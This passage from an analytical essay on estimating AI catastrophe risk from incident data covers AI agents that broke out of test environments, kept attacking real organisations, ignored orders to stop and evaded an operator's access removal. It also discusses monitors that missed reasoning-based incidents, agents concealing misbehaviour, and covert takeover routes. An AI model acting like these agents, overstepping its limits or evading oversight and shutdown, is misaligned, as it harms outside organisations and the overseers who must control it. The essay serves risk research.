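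These cases are probably a small sample. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that leading companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm. Anthropic hasn't published how many incidents its October review found, according to CafeF's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026).

### Which barriers failed

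The test of shared barriers can be applied to AI agents too. For an agent to escape human control for good, it would plausibly have to get past at least five barriers:

- **Training**, which should make the agent decline to do harm
- **Containment**, which should keep it away from systems it has no permission to use
- **Monitoring**, which should alert its developer in time
- **Outside defences**, such as the target's own security
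- **Shutdown**, meaning people's ability to stop the agent and recover once they know what it is doing

The table compares the agent incidents with two other AI failures: a deepfake investment scam and Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy.

| Event | Barriers that failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Training, containment, monitoring, outside defences | Only shutdown remained |
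| Claude Opus 4.7 | Training, containment, monitoring, outside defences | Only shutdown remained |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Training, containment, monitoring, some outside defences | The registry's security, after an hour |
| Internal research model | Containment, monitoring, outside defences | Training, but only after a break-in |
| AISI test | Training, containment | The maintainer's judgement |
| Visa forms | Training, monitoring | The department's processing |
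| Deepfake scam | None of the five | Not applicable, because a person was in charge |
| Invented refund policy | None of the five | Not applicable, because the chatbot only gave a wrong answer |

The deepfake scam has some bearing on a different kind of catastrophe, one caused by a person misusing AI. If the scammer used a commercial system, its safeguards failed, and someone who wanted AI help with a pathogen would have to defeat safeguards of the same general type. But the controls on biological questions are presumably stricter than those on images of celebrities, so a count of scams provides very little evidence about how often the biological controls would fail. The invented refund policy provides no evidence about either kind of catastrophe.

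None of the test incidents seriously challenged a developer's ability to shut down an agent. No developer is known to have tried to stop one of these agents and failed. The closest case in the scheming study is the agent that went through a user's inbox and ignored several orders to stop. Ignoring typed instructions is much less serious than preventing the owner from switching off the computer, but the case is at least some evidence about whether people can shut agents down.

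Anthropic later simulated the kind of test that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These rates estimate how often training fails to prevent such actions once containment has failed, which the incidents alone do not provide.

Reactor analysts put conditional probabilities like these on event trees. But these apply to one artificial scenario, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

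### Precursors or badly run tests?

One reason for scepticism is that all four Anthropic incidents took place in exercises built by the same supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore attributes the incidents to a problem in the supply of tests rather than to four independent failures by models. The agents had orders to break into something, and they ran without the safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic found that one released model's cyber filters would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth. It also found no sign that the agents had coordinated, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done.

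The four incidents share a cause, like the 10,000 conversations affected by one faulty update, which is a good reason not to treat them as four data points. They provide little information about how often containment fails across the industry. The shared cause is a weaker reason to leave them out altogether, because precursors often begin with somebody's mistake. Nuclear analysts still count the false alarm that a misplaced training tape caused in 1979, because they want to know which safeguards worked after the mistake.

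After the mistake in Anthropic's tests, the models' behaviour was worse than the company first thought. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may also have stopped only by chance, since it continued the attack in most replays.

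The Hugging Face incident is harder for the sceptics to explain. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, and they got out through an unknown flaw, whereas in Anthropic's tests nobody had closed the connection. Containment can still be improved. Sophos, a computer security company, advises people to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved otherwise. Better containment would make further breaches less likely, but it wouldn't show that agents would behave well if one happened.

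The posts on X, by contrast, describe ordinary use, so a badly configured test can't explain them, but most are unverified and many may record simple incompetence by the agent. Whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them hardly matters when the harm is a single deleted database, but it matters a great deal for a loss of control. A confused agent will usually stop when somebody corrects it, while an agent with a conflicting goal may look for a way around the correction.

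The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to which incidents are precursors. Events in which people opposed what an agent was doing and it continued are much more informative, even if they caused little damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a few. In one, an operator removed an agent's access to a chat service, and the agent kept posting through another agent's account. There would be no reason to include this in a database of harms, but it is closer to a loss of control than a case in which a stranger persuaded an agent to transfer crypto.

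On balance, the sceptics are right about the numbers but less convincing about what kind of event these incidents are. The Hugging Face breach and the Mythos 5 case are precursors in the reactor analysts' sense, because several barriers failed and a later one held. The visa forms are a marginal case. Most of the 698 incidents are too poorly documented to classify.

### Tests and ordinary use

An analyst who counts test incidents as precursors must still decide whether to record them with failures in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues try to exclude experiments because they want to know what happens when nobody has set up a situation to provoke scheming. Including test incidents would distort any incident rate, because testers choose difficult tasks, remove safeguards and run the same exercise many times. A company that tested more thoroughly would therefore seem to have more dangerous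 models.

There are two reasons to record test incidents somewhere. First, in all the cases above, the agents affected real organisations outside the test. Second, developers run their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version. A catastrophe could begin at that stage, and a record limited to released products would then contain nothing from the most dangerous period. California's collision reports for self-driving cars are a precedent, since they include cars that companies are still testing.

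Recording test events separately, with their own exposure, would avoid most of the distortion. Tests could have better denominators than ordinary use, because companies log every run. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth incident came to light, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million.

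Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of almost 3,000 because they divide nearly the same events by different denominators. The smaller denominator covers cyber tests in which a break-in was possible, while the larger includes huge numbers of transcripts in which the model probably had no opportunity to do comparable harm. The smaller one is more useful for estimating the probability of catastrophe because it comes closer to counting opportunities for harm. An analyst would also want to know how quickly companies were adding such opportunities, but none of the published reports includes this information.

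### Behaviour that a capable system conceals

People found these incidents partly because the agents didn't hide them. Claude left a full transcript each time, and users on X could see what their agents had done. An incident record therefore consists mostly of behaviour that agents didn't try to conceal, or concealed badly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented its real reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle for users to notice.

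If agents become better at concealment, the number of recorded incidents can fall while the danger grows. Suppose that 1,000 serious incidents happen in one year and agents hide 10% of them, so people find 900. Two years later there are 3,000 incidents and agents hide 80%, so people find 600, a third fewer than before, although incidents have tripled. This fall in the reporting probability is especially problematic because it happens fastest among the systems that matter most.

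An agent that never misbehaves and one that hides all its misbehaviour both produce an empty incident record, so the record gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Telling them apart requires another method, such as examining the model's internal workings.

Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident contains early signs of the problem, although the company says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of its internal activity gave weak evidence that the model sometimes overstated its confidence.

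The company also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's stated reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Both tests used incidents that people had already found, so they probably overstate how well the monitors would detect something new.

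Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. The delays in these cases support her argument. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident and more than two months to find the false police tip, even though nobody had hidden either.

### Catastrophes with no small version

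A few routes to catastrophe might produce no precursors. Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with people's and can judge whether it would succeed if it tried to take control. It has no reason to try when it would fail, so its first visible act of disobedience could be a successful attempt to take control.

One reply is that less capable systems would misjudge their chances and act too early, leaving a record of failed attempts. This is plausible, given how badly Claude misjudged whether it was on the real internet. But developers train their models to avoid the misbehaviour they find. If that training removes the underlying tendency, the danger has fallen. If it only teaches models to avoid the mistakes that got earlier ones caught, the early failures will stop while the danger remains. The incident record would look the same in both cases.

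A gradual handover of power could also go unrecorded in incident databases. Companies, armies and governments might let AI systems control more decisions every year because the systems make those decisions well, until people could no longer take back control. No system would have to malfunction, disobey or injure anyone. Each step would look like a successful product launch, so databases of harm and near harm would not include it.

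With such routes included, the calculation from precursors needs another term:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × escalation probability + rate of catastrophes without precursors

Incident records can help estimate only the risk from catastrophes that have precursors. Suppose precursors imply a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and someone thinks catastrophes without precursors could add up to 1 percentage point. The total is then between 0.1% and 1.1%, and even a perfect count of precursors would not narrow that range.

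## What AI incident data can do to a probability estimate

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and there has been no AI catastrophe. This part of the record is certainly complete, since nobody could overlook an event that killed a large share of humanity. Analysts can use it to set a limit on the probability of catastrophe without an incident database.

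### Four years without a catastrophe

With no catastrophes on record, dividing events by years gives a rate of zero. The usual formula for the variance of that estimate, the estimated rate divided by the number of years, also gives zero, so an analyst who applied both formulas mechanically would be certain that catastrophe is impossible. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts a frequentist, who may accept the zero, with a Bayesian, who starts from a prior (a view of the probability before seeing the data) and so gets an estimate above zero.

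Frequentists can also ask which rates would make four empty years surprising. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in four years is exp(−4λ), which falls to 5% when

λ = ln 20 / 4 ≈ 0.75 per year

With 95% confidence, then, there are fewer than three catastrophes every four years. This excludes almost nothing that anyone believes.

The empty record is also of little help in choosing between more plausible rates.

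| Annual probability of catastrophe | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |

Four years without a catastrophe are only 1.04 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as they are if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should therefore give the lower one a probability of 51%. The lower risk would become 20 times as likely as the higher one only after about 330 years without a catastrophe.

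A Bayesian estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. An analyst who treats every annual probability as equally plausible, as the nuclear modellers did for a launch decision, gets 1 in 6 after four safe years. A second analyst, who starts as if she had already seen 998 safe years, gets 1 in 1,004 from the same data, which is lower by a factor of 167.

Even the ratio of 1.04 may be too high. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect future systems to cause it, so they would have predicted four years without one almost as confidently as a sceptic would.

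### Multiplying precursors by a guess

Multiplying the precursor rate by the escalation probability uses more of the data. Suppose that there are between 5 and 50 serious precursors a year, depending on how strictly the analyst defines them, and that each has between a one in a million and a one in a hundred chance of becoming a catastrophe. Both ranges are invented. They give

lowest: 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 per year

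highest: 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 per year

The estimated rate ranges from one catastrophe every 200,000 years to one every two years. Uncertainty about the number of precursors contributes a factor of 10 to that range, and uncertainty about the escalation probability contributes a factor of 10,000.

| What the analyst knows | Catastrophes per year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges above | 0.000005 to 0.5 | 100,000 |
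| There are exactly 16 precursors a year | 0.000016 to 0.16 | 10,000 |
| Escalation probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | 100 |

Even a perfect reporting system would therefore leave a 10,000-fold range in the estimate. Reporting an average instead would hide that uncertainty. If every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely, the average is about 0.02 catastrophes a year. Lowering the highest escalation probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the average to about 0.003, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary upper limit.

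Precursors that end harmlessly lower the upper limit on the escalation probability, but very slowly. By the same calculation as for the nuclear incidents, it would take about 300 comparable, independent precursors, all ending harmlessly, to put the 95% upper limit below 1 in 100, and about three million to put it below 1 in a million.

Measuring some of the steps between a precursor and a catastrophe would help more. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* does something similar for ordinary losses, with the formula

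expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity

The middle factor serves as an escalation probability. Under the paper's assumptions, it equals the probability that a system carries out a faulty decision before anyone stops it. A company can estimate this probability by planting faults and recording how often its staff catch them. For a catastrophe, such tests can cover only the early steps. If escalation takes four steps and each is uncertain by a factor of 10, measuring one of them perfectly reduces the total uncertainty from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000.

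The paper's main example shows how one dramatic incident can mislead. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The paper assumes a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm, and concludes that each software deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. But this calculation treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss per deployment. It would give the same 98% even if Knight had deployed software safely 99 times before.

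Engineers can do better when they have accidents to learn from. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) estimates the probability of accidents involving humanoid robots with the formula

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

m is the number of different kinds of precursor, q measures how often they recur, and a and c set how quickly the probability changes with each. The threshold b is the number of kinds at which the probability starts to climb steeply, and its value is based on observed accidents. If a is 1 and precursors recur often, the probability is about 5% when m is three below the threshold and 95% when it is three above. There are no accidents from which to estimate the threshold for an AI catastrophe.

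### Bounds for what nobody reported

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a method for finding the lowest and highest values that missing data allow without guessing what the data contain. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends it for incident databases but gives no worked figures.

Suppose that AI agents broke out of their test environments 1,000 times in a year. Companies reported 100 of these breakouts, and in five of the 100 the agent reached another organisation's systems. The reported share is 5%. Among the 900 unreported breakouts, the number that reached outside systems could be anything from zero to 900, so the true share lies between 5 in 1,000 and 905 in 1,000, or 0.5% and 90.5%. In general, if u is the unreported fraction and r is the share among reported cases,

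(1 − u) × r ≤ true share ≤ (1 − u) × r + u

The width of the interval is always u. More reports narrow it only if they make up a larger fraction of the total.

An analyst can narrow the interval with an assumption about which cases go unreported. If companies are at least as likely to report breakouts that reached outsiders as those that didn't, the share that reached outsiders is at most 5% among unreported cases, and the interval shrinks to between 0.5% and 5%. If the agents that got furthest were also the best at hiding it, that share is at least 5%, and the interval runs from 5% to 90.5%. The first assumption seems reasonable for driverless cars, but it is much less safe for agents that can conceal what they do.

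The example also assumes that somebody knows there were 1,000 breakouts. Usually only the reported number is known, and it sets a lower limit on the true number but no upper limit. Mengesha and colleagues think AI under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Such a bound can help show that a harm is common, but it doesn't give a useful lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because the escalation probability could still be extremely small.

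### Old counts and new systems

All these calculations assume that past and future incidents come from the same process. Changes in the amount of use alone make this doubtful. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that a harm can be very unlikely in one interaction but likely over a year, because the risk accumulates across people and time. If the risk per task is constant and AI systems do as much work next year as in the past four years combined, the 95% limit for next year is 3 catastrophes instead of 0.75.

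AI systems also change. Trout and colleagues argue that new uses, safeguards and vulnerabilities emerge about as fast as agents' task lengths double. If task lengths double every four months, the system in a three-year-old incident could handle tasks only about 1/500 as long as today's systems can. There is no agreed way to discount old data for this, but one option is to halve their weight every four months. Four years of data then count for less than six months of current data, which raises the limit from 0.75 catastrophes a year to about 6.

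Old counts can be too high as well as too low, because developers fix faults. In an invented example, better training halves the chance that an agent breaks out during a task, but companies give agents five times as many tasks, and the agents' greater capability makes each breakout twice as likely to escalate. The number of breakouts then rises 2.5-fold and the risk of catastrophe rises fivefold.

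Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from tests of current systems as "quasi-actuarial data", a substitute for past losses. They also see an advantage in AI's rapid change, which could let insurers learn about ordinary losses much faster than with earlier technologies. They estimate that the cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, ten years for cars and 50 years for nuclear plants. But there are no past losses from an AI catastrophe to compare with the test scores, so nobody can check how well the scores predict one.

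### What incident forecasts predict

Sidhu and colleagues describe incident forecasting as estimating how often incidents will happen. The practice is established in other safety-critical fields, but they find that AI incident analysis is still at an early stage and mostly concerns causes and general patterns.

Most existing forecasts predict how many entries a database will have. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects future incidents from the OECD monitor's figures for January 2018 to October 2024. Monthly incidents passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper projects more than 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case, and a decline after 2025 in the best case, which assumes strong regulation.

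The forecast is now very hard to check because the OECD changed its method in November 2024, the month after the forecast's data end. The monitor's count fell to about 330 entries a month in 2025, sooner than in the forecast's best case, but the change of method may explain the drop.

Forecasts can also differ widely without a change in method. Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to the same data on deepfakes, and the models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

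A better forecast would help regulators decide how many staff they need, but they would learn little from it about catastrophe. A rise to 2,500 incidents a month could consist almost entirely of scams and deepfakes. Catastrophe would fall in the first phase of Abraham and colleagues' system, "no evidenced occurrence", where there are no incidents to extrapolate from.

### Updating between rival views

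Incidents can change a probability estimate without supplying a rate. The method is to take rival views of AI risk, ask how probable each one made the incident before it happened, and divide one answer by the other. The result is called a likelihood ratio:

odds after the incident = odds before × P(incident if view A is right) / P(incident if view B is right)

Suppose view A is that current methods of training and containing AI agents are weak, and view B is that they are mostly adequate. The incident is that, by the end of 2026, a leading developer's agents break into another organisation's systems and the developer takes at least a week to realise it. The Hugging Face breach fits this description. If such an event had a 60% chance on view A and a 20% chance on view B, the likelihood ratio is 3.

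Someone who gave view A a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should now have odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. To get a probability of catastrophe, that person also needs to know how likely catastrophe is under each view. Suppose it has a 20% chance of happening by 2050 if view A is right and a 0.1% chance if view B is right. The table adds a second person who started with much less confidence in view A.

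| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of view A before the breach | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of view A after it | 25% | 3% |
| Probability of catastrophe before | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Probability of catastrophe after | 5.1% | 0.7% |

Both should more than double their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but those estimates still differ by a factor of about seven. The incident indicates which way and how much to revise them, but the resulting estimates still depend on their priors and on the 20% and 0.1%, which are judgements.

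With this method, one well-documented incident can be enough to update a probability, whereas estimating a rate requires many. But treating related incidents as independent quickly produces false confidence. If each of four incidents has a ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 81, and the first person's probability for view A rises from 10% to 90%. If one shared cause explains all four, the correct ratio may be close to 3 and the probability only 25%. Anthropic's four break-ins are much closer to the second case because they shared a supplier.

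*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more detailed version called a Bayesian network. Analysts draw a diagram of the events that could lead to a disaster and give each one a probability that depends on the events before it. They can then revise these probabilities as they get data from capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents. But experts have to supply many of the starting probabilities, and the paper notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated ones from them.

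### "We predicted that"

After an incident, people on both sides often say they expected it. Those worried about loss of control see an agent that ignored its limits, while sceptics see a badly run test. If both sides really did expect it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither should change its mind much. For example, if the incident had a 90% chance under view A and an 80% chance under the other view, the ratio is 1.125, and the first person's probability for view A rises only from 10% to 11%.

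But it is easy to claim to have expected an incident after it has happened. One check is to ask what each side would have concluded if it had not happened. The probabilities of a breach and of no breach must add up to 100%, so if a breach supports a view, the absence of one has to count against it. In the example above, the chances of no breach were 40% on view A and 80% on view B, so no breach by the end of 2026 should have halved the odds on view A. Anyone who would have dismissed that result can't also claim the breach as strong support for view A.

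Another check is to look at details that the two sides would predict differently. Both would expect an agent to break into a system when its instructions tell it to and someone has left the internet connection open. They are less likely to agree on whether it would continue, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, after recognising that the target was a real company. An even better test would be whether an agent tries to stop its developer from shutting it down.

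The most reliable remedy is for both sides to write down in advance how likely they think it is that each of several precisely described events will happen by a set date. They should also predict what will be reported, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents whichever view is right. Even then, an incident can only favour one of the stated views over the other. If both are wrong about how a catastrophe would happen, a correctly calculated update may not make the estimate more accurate.

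### Scenarios priced by insurers

There seems to be no published estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe that uses incident data. A search of one preprint archive found none, but it was not exhaustive and would have missed insurers' private models. Jackson and colleagues report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

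*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. The method is modelled on an exercise in the American government's terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers receive a detailed fictional attack and estimate what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the instructions specify the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

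For AI, one group would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine these estimates with estimates for events that have happened, publish the result and start again with a new scenario. The underwriters would revise their figures as real incidents occurred. A scenario could also begin with a real incident, so that the underwriters would have to judge only what might follow.

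The proposal is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who relies on history will underestimate the expected loss. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and a cost of $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario unaided will, on average, leave out $800 million of that expected loss.

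This proof takes the underwriters' figures as the standard of comparison. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in that part of the model they assume the errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrate vivid stories, each new scenario could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and hope that keeping the two groups separate will make the underwriters more sceptical. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI scenarios, and the paper gives no estimate of AI risk.

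The terrorism exercise is also a precedent for only half of the task, because insurers use it mainly to estimate how much an attack would cost. For an AI catastrophe, the probability is harder to estimate than the cost. Trout and colleagues, who also want insurers and regulators to develop AI catastrophe scenarios, offer some encouragement. They report that insurers priced nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s, despite having very little loss data. But a reactor has a known design, and engineers could study how its parts might fail.

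Carpenter and colleagues warn that if the scenarios are published, a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one they hadn't imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the probabilities.
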